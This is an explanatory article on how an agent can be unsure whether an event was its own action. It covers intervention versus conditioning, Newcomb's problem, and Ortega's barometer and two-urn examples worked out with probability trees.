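# Uncertainty about one's own agency, and whether "that was my action" can be a hypothesis

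## What it means to count an event as one's own action

In decision theory and artificial intelligence research, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. It learns from both what it sees and what it does, but in different ways, so it needs a rule for counting an event as its own action rather than something that merely happened. That rule is the agent's *action classification*. Most theories of rational choice assume that the agent already has a correct classification. Uncertainty about one's own agency arises when that assumption fails and the agent does not know whether, or in what sense, a past or imminent event is its own doing.

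Suppose a woman sits at a workbench with one hand resting on a lamp switch. The hand moves and the lamp comes on. She may have moved her hand herself, or a colleague returning from lunch may have knocked her elbow as he squeezed past her chair. The bench is lit either way, so the cause of the movement hardly matters to what happens next, but it matters a good deal to what she can infer about what happened before. If her elbow was knocked, somebody is behind her, most likely the colleague. If she moved her hand because she wanted more light, the movement gives her no reason to think that he has returned.

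### Evidence about causes

Bayesian probability theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, quantifies the difference. Suppose that before her hand moved, she thought there was a 50% chance that the colleague was back. This is her *prior*. Suppose also that the chance of something jolting her arm onto the switch is 40% if he is back and 10% if he is not, since chairs slip and muscles twitch anyway. These are *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis. If she knows that a jolt moved her hand, she multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.20 and 0.05, and rescales the results to sum to one. Her probability that he is back rises to 80%, which is her *posterior*. Revising beliefs this way is called *conditioning*. She treats the event as evidence about everything correlated with it, including its causes.

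None of this arithmetic applies if she flipped the switch on a whim. The 40% and the 10% describe how outside causes move her hand, and her decision replaced that process, so she should stay at 50%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this kind of replacement an *intervention*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes his work, an intervention frees a variable from its usual causes, sets its value by a new mechanism and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. On a causal diagram, this means erasing the arrows that point into the variable and keeping those that point out of it. The value is then still evidence about the variable's effects, but no longer about its usual causes. Hausman (2010), in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, similarly distinguishes conditioning, which takes the probability distribution as given, from intervening,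 which changes it.

People make this distinction without any notation. A person who has just pressed her own doorbell does not take the chime as good evidence of a visitor. *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (Bowers and Timberlake, 2018) uses this example in re-examining a well-known experiment on whether rats reason the same way. The rats first learned, in separate sessions, that a light preceded a tone and that the same light preceded food. They were then given a lever. For one group, touching the lever sounded the tone, while the other group heard the tones at the same times regardless of what they did. A rat that took the light to be the common cause of the tone and the food should expect food after an unexplained tone, but expect it less after a tone it had produced itself. The rats did check the food trough less after tones they had produced.

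The rats may not have done so by reasoning about causes. Critics of the original study replied that a rat busy with a lever has less time for the trough. Bowers and Timberlake repeated the test with twenty rats, recorded more kinds of behaviour in finer detail, and found patterns that fitted neither explanation. They attribute the difference to the animals' state of motivation when they pressed the lever. So the behaviour agrees with what a Bayesian would predict, but it is weak evidence that a rat holds anything like the belief "I made that sound". The discount also need not be total. In the doorbell example, the chime has two possible causes, and knowing that one of them operated makes the other less likely without excluding it, since a visitor could arrive at the same moment.

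The same act can also be evidence for one person and not for another. In *General Propositions and Causality* (1929), Ramsey held that a person's present volition is irrelevant for her to any past event, but can be a sign of the past for other people, or for herself later. *The practical arrow*, by the philosopher Huw Price, gives the example of a woman choosing a certain doughnut. An onlooker may reasonably treat her choice as a sign that she grew up in Berlin. But it would make no sense for her to choose that doughnut in order to have grown up there, even if she had forgotten where she spent her childhood, because choosing it for that purpose would undermine the usual link between taste and birthplace.

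### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should disregard what her own choice indicates about the past. They rank her options by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if she takes that option. The two sides interpret this "if" differently. In *evidential decision theory*, it means conditioning on the option, so the agent chooses the option that would be the best news. In *causal decision theory*, it means something close to intervention, so she chooses the option with the best expected effects and ignores what the choice reveals about its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls these two qualities "auspiciousness" and "efficacy", and an option that has one usually has the other.

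The standard case in which they differ is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that she would take both. She knows all this.

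| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, the evidential calculation gives an expected payoff of $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and $11,000 for taking both, so an evidential theorist takes one box. A causal theorist takes both, because the million is already in place or already absent and her choice does not alter that. Whatever probability she gives to the million being there, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

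Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists usually reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that this is no reason to be irrational. Neither side has won. *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki reports that in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favored two boxes and 31.2% favored one.

At these stakes, the evidential calculation favours taking one box once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, argue that such problems are fairly common, since spouses, employers and parents all predict people somewhat better than chance. They also describe a case in which the evidential answer seems foolish. In an imaginary world, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting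 it is pleasant and harms nobody, but people who pet kittens are more likely to carry the parasite, so an agent following evidential theory refrains, even though refraining has no effect on whether she has the parasite.

In both stories the two theorists agree about the pay-offs and about how the world works. According to Everitt and colleagues, they differ only in that the evidential theorist updates the agent's belief about a hidden state, such as the contents of the box, on the act under consideration, while the causal theorist does not. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that the disputes depend on whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about, and concluded that much of the debate was therefore misplaced. If they are right, much of the quarrel over Newcomb's problem is about how to classify the agent's own choice.

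### Four kinds of doubt

"Was that my action?" can express several different doubts, and an agent may have one of them without the others.

The woman at the bench is unsure of *authorship*, whether she or the world produced the event. A modeller can represent this doubt with an *authorship variable*, which takes one value if the agent moved the hand and another if something else did. Philosophers often introduce the topic with a question from Wittgenstein: what is left over if one subtracts the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it? *Remarks on the "Thickness" of Action Description* (2022) warns against this use of the passage. Wittgenstein gave the question to an imagined interlocutor and rejected it, so it is weak support for the idea that some extra ingredient turns movement into action. An authorship variable does not require such an ingredient, only that the two possible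 histories of the movement differ in some way that bears on what the agent believes.

A person can be certain that she produced an event and still wonder whether her choice was an *intervention*, independent of the earlier causes that interest her. Suppose the woman flips the switch because she has heard her colleague's voice in the corridor and knows that he likes the bench well lit. The act is entirely hers, but it also gives an onlooker good evidence that he is back. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability, atmospheric pressure governs both a barometer's reading and the weather. An experimenter who looks up the pressure and then sets the dial to match it has acted freely in the ordinary sense, yet the dial setting is still correlated with storms. On the interventionist account, an action qualifies as an intervention because of its causal relations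 and not because a person performed it, so a randomising device could also produce an intervention without anyone acting. Newcomb's problem for someone unsure whether her choice is an intervention combines this doubt with a decision.

Another question is what her *options* are. If the switch is jammed or her arm has gone numb, she can choose to try to turn on the lamp, but not to turn it on. Decision theory usually starts from a given list of options. Everitt and colleagues allow for a gap between the actions an agent plans and the ones it takes, because an agent that is part of the world it acts on may have its workings altered by that world.

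Knowing one's own behaviour causes a related difficulty. If an agent assigns probabilities to its own acts (*self-prediction*) and becomes certain that it will leave the switch alone, the probability of flipping it is zero, and a calculation conditional on flipping it divides by zero. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) count this among the basic obstacles for an agent that reasons about itself as part of its environment. Everitt and colleagues avoid it by requiring their agent's model to give every action some positive probability. This keeps the formulas well defined, but it means the agent can never be sure what it will do.

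The last doubt is about the *output channel*, that is, which physical events are the agent's outputs. Demski and Garrabrant contrast a man playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and sees it only through the screen, with a robot that lives inside the world it is trying to change and has no such clear boundary. If a second robot runs the same program and has had the same experiences, should the first one choose as though it controlled both? A complete list of physical causes would not obviously settle this, because the robot could know which motor moved which arm and still not know which movements to count as following from its decision.

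The doubts also arise at different times. Doubt about authorship usually comes after the event, when there is something to explain, while doubt about options comes before a choice. So even if an agent cannot sensibly assign probabilities to the options she is weighing, she may still be able to assign a probability to having moved her hand a minute ago.

The cases people have studied differ in which of these things is uncertain. In the textbook version of Newcomb's problem, authorship and options are settled, but the independence of the choice is disputed. Authorship is in question when an unknown picker draws from an urn, and in experiments where people or language models misjudge what they did. Someone who suspects that nothing is up to her is unsure of her options. For a universal agent, an idealised reasoner whose prior covers every computable environment, the problem is the output channel,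 because something has to mark certain events in a modelled world as the agent's own.

### The split that textbooks assume

Engineers seldom face these doubts because they decide in advance which events count as a system's actions. Ortega (2015) observes in *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* that classical decision theory, control theory and artificial intelligence all assume a clear-cut distinction between actions and observations, and that AI textbooks describe an agent as any system with sensors and effectors. For many purposes the assumption is true. A chess program influences the game only through its moves, and the board holds no other information about the program.

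The built-in answer has a side effect, though. Adaptive Agents' *Measure-Theoretic Causality*, Ortega's tutorial on the same ideas, describes a robot that treats all its actions as interventions. Such a robot always sees itself as the originator of its actions, even when its internal state fully determined them. It does so because of the bookkeeping rule, and it would see itself as the originator of any event the rule labeled as an action.

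Ortega thinks a subject constructs the boundary between self and world, as children learn that their limbs belong to them. On his account, a subject who sees an event as coming from herself marks it with an intervention. He leaves open what criterion she uses, whether she must learn it as a Bayesian hypothesis, and what she gains from drawing the boundary at all. But he adds that if she does have to learn which events are her actions, she can classify an event unambiguously only when no hypothesis offers a competing explanation of it. For the woman at the bench, the knock on her elbow is a competing explanation.

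## How beliefs change when an agent counts a barometer reading as its own doing

Ortega's own example uses a barometer instead of the lamp. An extraterrestrial visitor has noticed that the weather and the height of a mercury column vary together, but she does not know which drives the other. She gives equal probability to the hypotheses that the weather moves the mercury and that the mercury moves the weather. Under the second hypothesis, pushing the column down would change the weather.

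The weather is either sunny or rainy, and the barometer reading is either low or high. Ortega pairs low readings with sunshine and high readings with rain, the reverse of a real barometer, so a low reading with rain is unusual in this example. The visitor encounters this combination, and what she should conclude depends on whether she only observed the low reading or caused it herself.

### The probability tree

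An ordinary causal diagram does not help her, because drawing the arrow between weather and barometer requires choosing a hypothesis first. One could add a node for the hypothesis and let its value determine which way the arrow points, but Ortega observes that the result is no longer a causal diagram and that the standard theory has no rules for inference from it. He uses a *probability tree* instead.

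Each fork in the tree represents one question, and each branch carries the probability of one answer, given the answers nearer the root. The forks follow the order of causes, which may differ from the order in which the visitor finds things out, as Ortega notes in an earlier paper, *Bayesian Causal Induction* (2011). For example, she may read the barometer before she looks at the sky, even if the sky came first.

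The first fork is between the two hypotheses, each with probability 1/2. If the weather drives the barometer, the next fork is the weather, which is sunny or rainy with probability 1/2 each. The reading comes last, and it is low with probability 3/4 in sunshine and 1/4 in rain. If the barometer drives the weather, the reading comes first and is low or high with probability 1/2 each. Sunshine then follows with probability 3/4 after a low reading and 1/4 after a high one.

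Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of a complete history. The path "weather first, sunny, low" has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/16, and so does "barometer first, low, sunny". Each of the other three combinations of weather and reading is also equally probable under both hypotheses, so the visitor could watch the weather and the barometer for years without learning which one drives the other.

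### Finding the reading low and setting it low

Suppose she finds the reading low. A low reading had probability 1/2 under each hypothesis, so her credence stays at 1/2. Then she sees rain. A low reading with rain had probability 1/8 under each hypothesis, so her credence remains 1/2.

Suppose she pushes the mercury down herself. The tree has three forks at which the reading becomes low or high. The probability of low is 3/4 if the weather came first and is sunny, 1/4 if it came first and is rainy, and 1/2 if the reading comes first. She can't act with these probabilities because she doesn't know which fork she has reached. Ortega therefore has her correct the tree for this ignorance before she conditions on anything.

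She first finds what Ortega calls the *critical bifurcations*, the forks where at least one branch can lead to a low reading and at least one other cannot. The three forks for the reading qualify, but the fork for the hypothesis and the fork where the weather is settled first do not, because a low reading remains possible down every branch.

At each of the three critical bifurcations, she then sets the probability of "high" to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one, so the probability of "low" becomes 1. Every other probability in the tree stays the same. After making these changes, she conditions on the low reading as if she had observed it.

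| History | Original probability | After finding "low" | After setting "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather drives barometer: sunny, then low | 3/16 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Weather drives barometer: rainy, then low | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Barometer drives weather: low, then sunny | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Barometer drives weather: low, then rainy | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The two right-hand columns differ because the visitor divides by different numbers. When she finds the reading low, she divides the probability of all four histories by 1/2, the overall probability of a low reading. When she sets it low, she divides each history's probability by the probability of "low" at that history's fork, which is 3/4 in the first row, 1/4 in the second and 1/2 in the last two. Likewise, in Ortega's general definition, if a path runs through several critical bifurcations, she divides its probability by the product of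 the probabilities that survive the pruning at each.

The last two rows are the same whether she finds the reading or sets it. On the hypothesis in those rows, the reading causes the weather, so there is no earlier weather for it to be evidence about. The label "my action" affects her beliefs only through the hypothesis that something she cannot see would have influenced the reading if she had not set it.

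Setting the reading does not by itself favour either hypothesis, since the first two rows and the last two still add up to 1/2 each. The evidence arrives with the rain. If the barometer drove the weather, her push would have made sunshine three times as likely as rain. If the weather drives the barometer, her push had no effect on the sky, and rain was as likely as sunshine. Her new probability that the weather drives the barometer is

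(1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 2/3.

If the sun had come out instead, the same calculation would have lowered her probability to 2/5. The weather became evidence because of her act, although the act itself gave her none.

The 2011 paper contains an earlier version of this example, a box with a green and a red light that tend to be on together. Seeing both lights on leaves the probability of "green causes red" at 1/2. Turning the green light on with a switch and then seeing the red one light up raises it to 3/5. Ortega draws on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out", which means that nobody can reach causal conclusions from statistics without first supplying some causal knowledge. In both examples, the subject supplies the knowledge that one of the events was her own doing.

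The order of events matters too. If the visitor sees the rain first and then pushes the mercury down, the same rules leave her belief at 1/2. This is sensible because rain that has already fallen cannot be an effect of her push. In *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees*, Genewein, McGrath, Delétang and colleagues (2020) gave algorithms for these operations on any finite tree. They noted that nobody had yet worked out in general when observing and intervening can be swapped without changing the result.

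### A game against a player with secrets

Pearl introduced interventions to describe manipulation, such as an experimenter turning a dial. Ortega arrives at the same operation by asking what a subject is allowed to know. He describes the subject's experience as a game between two players, *I* and *W*, for the self and the world. Her actions are *I*'s moves and her observations are *W*'s. *W* sees the whole game and can also make secret moves, which *I* knows about but cannot see.

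In the barometer game, *W* secretly picks the hypothesis, and may also pick the weather, before *I* chooses the reading. *I* can't tell the three forks for the reading apart, so *I* has to treat them alike. Game theorists call such a group of positions an *information set*, an idea Ortega traces to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work. He thinks they had, in effect, a theory of interventions decades before anyone used the name, and that few people have noticed.

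He illustrates the point with a small game in which Black should go left from one position and right from another, and gets nothing if she mixes them up. If Black can see which position she is in, an onlooker who knows her strategy can infer the position from her move. If she cannot tell the positions apart and each is equally likely, left and right are equally good, and no one can learn anything about the position from her choice. Her move is then independent of the earlier moves, just as the low reading is independent of the weather in the corrected tree.

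Ortega compares this to dreaming. A dreamer's mind composes everything the other people in the dream say, yet what they say can surprise her. Adaptive Agents gives the example of a robot that dreams of a friend describing his trouble with a coffee machine. The robot's model generates the friend's memories, but the part that plays the robot has no access to them. Ortega suggests that the same partition exists in waking life, and that a subject counts as her own whatever comes from the side that doesn't surprise her.

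### What a wrong label costs

So far we have assumed that the visitor knows whether she pushed the mercury down or found it already low. Ortega stops after a single reading, but we can use his numbers to work out what happens if she repeatedly mislabels her readings.

Suppose the weather does drive the barometer, she takes one reading on each of twenty days, and no day's weather affects the next. If she sets the mercury each day and knows it, the weather will match her setting about half the time. Ten matches and ten mismatches would raise her probability for the true hypothesis from 50% to about 95%. If she instead mistakes the readings for observations, she stays at 50% however long she continues.

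The opposite mistake, believing that she sets the mercury when she only watches it, is worse. The usual combination turns up on about fifteen of the twenty days because the weather moves the barometer, but she takes this as evidence that her settings change the weather. Her probability for the true hypothesis drops to about 7%, and more readings would only make her more confident that she controls the weather.

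Ortega's mark for an action, though, actually marks independence from the causes in question. It would fit a coin toss that set the mercury, but not a visitor who set the mercury to match the sky, as the experimenter in the earlier example matched a dial to the pressure. Ortega can treat it as a mark for authorship because in his game *I* never sees *W*'s secret moves, so whatever *I* does is independent of them.

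### "What is an Action?"

Ortega asks how the subject gets the label. The difficulty he sees starts with how the correction changes her beliefs. Before she acts, she gives "low" and "high" a probability of 1/2 each. After she corrects the tree, but before she conditions on the reading, she gives them probabilities of 1 and 0. She has gone from completely undecided to certain that she was going to do this all along.

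She also cannot recover the original tree from the corrected one, because the corrected tree does not contain the 3/4, the 1/4 and the 1/2 that she overwrote, and many different trees would have led to the same result. A barometer that followed the weather almost perfectly and one that had nothing to do with it would both end up with a 1 at each fork. The only trace of the intervention is that the reading is now independent of the weather, since it is low in either case.

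Ortega says that we can identify a variable as an action if we can think of it as the result of an intervention. The sign of an action would then be its independence from earlier causes. But he asks how the subject can tell that this independence wasn't there before she supposedly intervened. A barometer that had been jammed at "low" since it was made would always have had a probability of 1 at each fork. She cannot tell from her present beliefs whether she set the barometer or found a broken one.

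Irreversibility is the weaker part of this argument. Ordinary conditioning destroys information too, since someone who merely observes a low reading can no longer recover from her new beliefs how likely she thought a high one was. An agent could also keep a copy of the old tree and compare it with the new one. She would then see that the reading used to depend on the weather and no longer does, which would rule out the possibility that she had always believed the barometer was jammed.

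However, she could not use the copy to determine whether the reading was her doing. The tree changed because she classified the reading as her action and applied the correction. Comparing the two versions would show her that she had made that classification, but she would find the same difference if she had made it by mistake. This is the stronger part of Ortega's argument, and it holds even for an agent with a perfect memory. The justification for the classification must come from something other than the change in belief it produces.

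Ortega then lists his three open questions: what the criterion is and how far it is arbitrary, whether the subject has to learn it as a Bayesian hypothesis, and whether she gains anything from the distinction. His example partly answers the last, because a visitor who only watches never moves from 1/2, while one who acts can do better. He also compares interventions to antibodies, which maintain the body's boundary by identifying what is foreign to it. A subject without interventions, he writes, would experience her life as a "film with no recognizable protagonist". This describes life without the distinction, but it does not explain how anyone comes to draw it correctly.

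He raises the second question but doesn't settle it, adding only that a competing explanation would make a learned classification ambiguous. The jammed barometer is such an explanation, because it predicts a low reading as firmly as her own push does. If she gives it any prior probability, a low reading cannot make her certain that she set it.

The remark is about certainty, so it does not rule out partial belief. Somebody who gives a competing explanation a probability of 10% can still think it 90% likely that the reading was her doing, just as she can think it 90% likely to rain. But she then loses the sharp division between actions and observations that decision theory starts from, because that division requires every competing explanation to have a probability of zero. Ortega does not build a model for such partial beliefs. The tree would need a fork for whether the reading was her action,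 with the ordinary update on one branch and the corrected update on the other.

Ortega presents all of this in an essay that is also about the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. In Ortega's reading, Lacan locates agency in a break in an otherwise regular chain of symbols, and a person later claims that break as her own. Ortega identifies the break with a causal intervention. As he notes, the mathematics does not depend on this comparison.

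### Actions as events that an observer cannot predict

Ortega's subject recognises her own side of the game because it doesn't surprise her. Martin Biehl, who works on formal definitions of agents, starts from an onlooker's view and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that an event looks like an action when the onlooker cannot predict it.

Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, consider a passive observer with a memory. If she sees the same thing on two occasions with her memory in the same state, but what comes next differs, nothing available to her explains the difference. She therefore suspects a hidden mechanism, and Biehl and Polani call this an *apparent action*. They measure the amount of apparent action in a sequence by the conditional entropy of the next observation given the present one and the observer's memory, which is zero when she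 can always tell what comes next.

On this definition, the same event can be an action for one observer and not for another. A ball flying through the air shows no apparent actions to someone who remembers where it was a moment ago, because two successive positions are enough to work out its path. Someone without that memory could see the ball in the same place twice, once going up and once coming down, and could not explain why it moved differently each time. In his doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), Biehl mentions lightning, which people attributed to Zeus until they understood the mechanism. He suspects that human actions would also stop looking special to anyone who could follow how a whole brain works.

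The thesis also gives a definition that does not depend on any particular observer. Biehl works with simple model universes such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which fixed rules determine each cell's next state from the current states of its neighbours. Philosophers often say that an action is something an individual makes happen rather than something that happens to it. Biehl and Polani (2017) explain in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* that no pattern of cells in such a universe can make anything happen beyond what the rules already produce.

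They therefore define actions by comparing possible histories. An entity is a pattern of cells extended over time. It performs an action at a given moment if there is another possible history in which, at that moment, an entity occupies the same cells and everything outside them is the same as in the actual history, but the two entities differ one step later. An observer elsewhere on the grid is in the same state in both histories, so she cannot know which future is coming. This holds for every observer outside the entity, so Biehl does not need to define "observer".

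This approach has trouble with random events. If the rules of the universe involve chance, no possible observer can predict an event that is independent of everything else, so by this reasoning the event would be an action in the fullest sense. In the 2015 paper, a Brownian particle, a speck that molecules jostle at random, does show apparent actions. Biehl and Polani keep it from counting as an agent only by adding a second requirement, apparent goal-directedness, on which the particle scores very low. They measure this by how far a standard compression program can shorten the record of the particle's movements.

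Biehl agrees that random events should not count as the actions of agents. He considers requiring that an observer outside the universe, who could see everything in it, be able to predict an entity's actions from its hidden workings. A truly random event would fail this test. But he leaves the requirement out of his definition and relies on the choice of entities to exclude random events. The entities he proposes are patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. An event independent of everything else could not belong to such a pattern, so it could not be one of its actions. Biehl and Polani also suggest that independent events are of little use for reaching a goal, although they concede that random number generators may be a counterexample.

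The barometer example has the same problem. If a random jolt pushes the mercury down, no onlooker can predict it, and the reading is independent of the weather. The visitor may then reason to 2/3 just as she would if she had pushed it down herself, even though nobody has acted. Biehl can exclude the jolt because he has decided beforehand which events belong to which entity. Ortega can't do the same, because on his account the subject draws the boundary between herself and the world partly by deciding which events are her actions.

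## Two urns and an unknown picker

In an appendix to the essay with the barometer example, Ortega describes a game with two urns. The game's numbers are simple enough that we can build the tree he left out, with a fork for whether an event was the agent's own action.

Urn A holds three black balls and one white, and urn B holds one black and three white. Urn A starts on the left. Somebody swaps the urns with probability 1/2. Somebody then picks the left or right urn, and somebody draws a ball from it and shows its colour. The rule is to pick the left urn with probability 3/4 if the urns were not swapped and 1/4 if they were. A picker who follows the rule therefore picks urn A with probability 3/4, whether or not the urns were swapped.

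Ortega again calls the players *I* and *W*. We can think of *I* as a woman playing the game and *W* as the dealer. The dealer always decides on the swap and draws the ball, but either of them may pick.

### When she knows who picked

Suppose the dealer picks the left urn. He knows whether he swapped the urns, so he can follow the rule, and his pick is evidence about the swap. Her probability that he swapped them falls from 1/2 to

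(1/2 × 1/4) ÷ (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4) = 1/4.

If he then draws a black ball, a swap becomes even less likely. The left urn yields black with probability 1/4 after a swap and 3/4 otherwise, so her probability falls to

(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4) ÷ (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4) = 1/10.

Now suppose the dealer works behind a screen and she picks. She can't follow the rule, because she doesn't know whether he swapped the urns. In Ortega's treatment, she averages the two cases, so she picks left with probability 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. This changes the probabilities of the game's outcomes. For example, the probability of a swap followed by a right-hand pick drops from 3/8 to 1/4.

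If she picks left and conditions on it with the original odds, she again gets 1/4 for a swap. Her blind choice would then have given her evidence about something the dealer did earlier, which Ortega says violates common sense. If she treats her pick as an intervention, her probability of a swap stays at 1/2. Drawing a black ball then lowers it to 1/4, because the left urn is three times as likely to yield black if there was no swap as if there was one. Ortega concludes that a subject never learns from her own actions themselves, only from their effects.

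### When she doesn't know who picked

Ortega doesn't consider a player who is unsure who picked, so the following example extends his game. Suppose a fair coin decides which of them picks in each round. Later, the woman finds an old notebook with "left" written beside one round. She remembers the rules, but not the round, and the notebook doesn't record who picked.

She can represent this doubt with an authorship variable that has the values "I picked" and "the dealer picked", each with a prior probability of 1/2. In 64 typical rounds, she picks in 32 and takes the left urn in 16 of those, 8 after a swap and 8 without one. The dealer picks in the other 32 and also takes the left urn in 16, but only 4 of these follow a swap. The drawn balls divide the 32 "left" rounds as follows.

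| Rounds in which somebody picked left | She picked | The dealer picked |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, black ball | 2 | 1 |
| Swap, white ball | 6 | 3 |
| No swap, black ball | 6 | 9 |
| No swap, white ball | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |

The word "left" is no evidence about who picked, since she and the dealer each account for 16 of the 32 rounds. Of these rounds, 12 follow a swap, so her probability of a swap is 3/8, halfway between the 1/2 she would have if she knew she had picked and the 1/4 she would have if she knew the dealer had.

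Suppose the notebook also records a black ball. That leaves 18 rounds. She picked in 8 of them, so her probability of having picked falls to 4/9. Three of the 18 follow a swap, so her probability of a swap falls to 1/6. Black counts slightly against her having picked because the dealer tends to choose the mostly black urn and she can't favor it. A white ball would have raised her probability of having picked to 8/14, or 4/7.

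The same calculation works without counting rounds. She first finds the probability of the evidence under each value of the authorship variable. If she picked, "left, black" has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the dealer picked, it has probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/16. Bayes' rule then gives her probability of having picked:

(1/2 × 1/4) ÷ (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 5/16) = 4/9.

Her belief about the swap is a mixture of the two beliefs she would have if she knew who picked, weighted by these new probabilities:

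P(swap | evidence) = P(I picked | evidence) × P(swap | evidence, I picked) + P(dealer picked | evidence) × P(swap | evidence, dealer picked).

For "left, black" this is 4/9 × 1/4 + 5/9 × 1/10 = 1/6, as before. The formula would reduce to Ortega's intervention if her prior for having picked were 1, and to ordinary conditioning if it were 0.

She learns little about who picked from a single round. Suppose she knows that the same person picked in every round on a page. Each black ball multiplies the odds that it was her by 4/5, and each white ball multiplies them by 4/3. If she picked, about half the balls should be white, and after a hundred rounds with fifty of each colour, her probability of having picked would be about 96%. She would need fewer rounds if the notebook also recorded the swaps. Her odds would fall by a third each time the picker got the mostly black urn and double each time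 the picker got the other urn. After twenty rounds with ten of each, her probability would be about 95%. The colours would then add nothing, because they depend only on which urn the ball came from.

So far, "left" alone has told her nothing about who picked, but this is only because she and the dealer take the left urn equally often. Suppose she knows that when she can't see the urns, she picks left 90% of the time out of habit. The dealer still picks left half the time overall. "Left" then has probability 0.9 if she picked and 0.5 if he did, so her probability of having picked rises to

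(1/2 × 0.9) ÷ (1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.5) = 9/14,

or about 64%. "Right" would have lowered it to 1/6. Ortega's conclusion that a subject never learns from her own actions therefore assumes that she knows they are hers. If she does not, an action she actually performed can change her beliefs about who acted, and also about the swap.

### Why her own pick does not get probability 1

After an intervention, Ortega's corrected tree gives the chosen urn a probability of 1, but it would be a mistake for her to use this number as the likelihood of "left" under "I picked". Comparing it with the dealer's 1/2 would raise her probability of having picked from 1/2 to 2/3 if the notebook recorded "left", and the same reasoning would raise it to 2/3 if the notebook recorded "right". She would then know before opening the notebook that her probability would rise, but a prior has to equal the average of the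 posteriors she expects to have.

She needs the probability that she would pick left, assessed before she knows which urn she picked. Ortega's appendix contains the right figures. He lists the probabilities of the whole game after she chooses left and after she chooses right, then averages them, which gives "left" a probability of 1/2.

Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, describe an agent that is correct to give its own past actions a likelihood of 1. The agent is uncertain about its environment but knows which past events were its own actions, and a rule marks each of them as an intervention. Every hypothesis about the environment gives these actions a likelihood of 1, so the factor cancels when the hypotheses are compared. The factor does not cancel when one hypothesis is that the agent acted and the other is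 that it didn't.

The agent in that paper can even be unsure which variable it should set. Ortega and Braun return to the box with a green and a red light, in which either light might control the other. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, flips the switch that hypothesis calls for, and sees what both lights do. This method is called *Thompson sampling*. In ten simulated runs for each direction of causation, the agent became confident of the correct direction. But it always knows which switch it flipped, so it never has the doubt that the woman with the notebook has.

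### A dealer who doesn't look

The authorship variable affected the probabilities because the dealer knew about the swap and the woman did not. Suppose a second dealer never looks at the urns and picks by tossing a coin. Like the woman, he picks left half the time whether or not there was a swap, so every combination of swap, pick and colour has the same probability whether he or she picked.

If all three people were equally likely beforehand to be the picker, then after "left, black" the probability is 4/13 each for her and the coin-tossing dealer, and 5/13 for the informed dealer. More rounds by the same picker could rule out the informed dealer or make it almost certain that he is the picker, but they could never change the ratio between her probability and the coin-tosser's, which is set by her prior.

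Conversely, if she had peeked behind the screen before picking and then followed the rule, her rounds would look exactly like the informed dealer's. The urns therefore provide evidence about whether the picker knew of the swap, which is evidence about who picked only if she already knows which candidates were informed. Her 90% habit would distinguish her from the coin-tosser, but not from someone else with the same habit.

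She can't tell whether she or the coin-tosser picked, but this doesn't matter if she only wants to know about the swap. After "left, black", the probability of a swap is 1/4 either way. It does matter if the picker was supposed to pay for the round.

### Knowing whether she knows

Ortega also considers adding a variable to the game, but his purpose is to describe a player who has one rule for picking when she can see the swap and another for when she can't. He first considers specifying the two rules separately. This breaks the laws of probability, because her overall chance of picking left has to be the average of her chances with and without a swap. With his numbers that average is 1/2, which rules out a habit of picking left 90% of the time.

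He then tries adding a variable, KnowsSwap, which records whether she knows about the swap. This removes the contradiction, since she can now have a different rule for each value. But she might not know the value of KnowsSwap either. She would then need KnowsKnowsSwap, and so on up "an infinite tower of indicator variables". Ortega finds this unsatisfactory and goes back to treating her choice as an intervention.

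In the game with the notebook, the authorship variable is equivalent to KnowsSwap, since "the dealer picked" and "the picker knew about the swap" are true in exactly the same rounds, so it faces the same regress. She assumed that a fair coin decided who would pick, but the dealer may have decided after he knew whether there was a swap, letting her pick in 3/4 of the rounds with a swap and only 1/4 of the others. In 64 rounds, she would then pick after 24 swaps and 8 non-swaps. Picking blindly, she would take the left urn in half of each, or 12 swaps and 4 non-swaps. Even if she were certain that she had picked "left" without any information, she should therefore put the probability of a swap at 12/16, or 3/4, because being allowed to pick is evidence of a swap even though her choice of urn is not.

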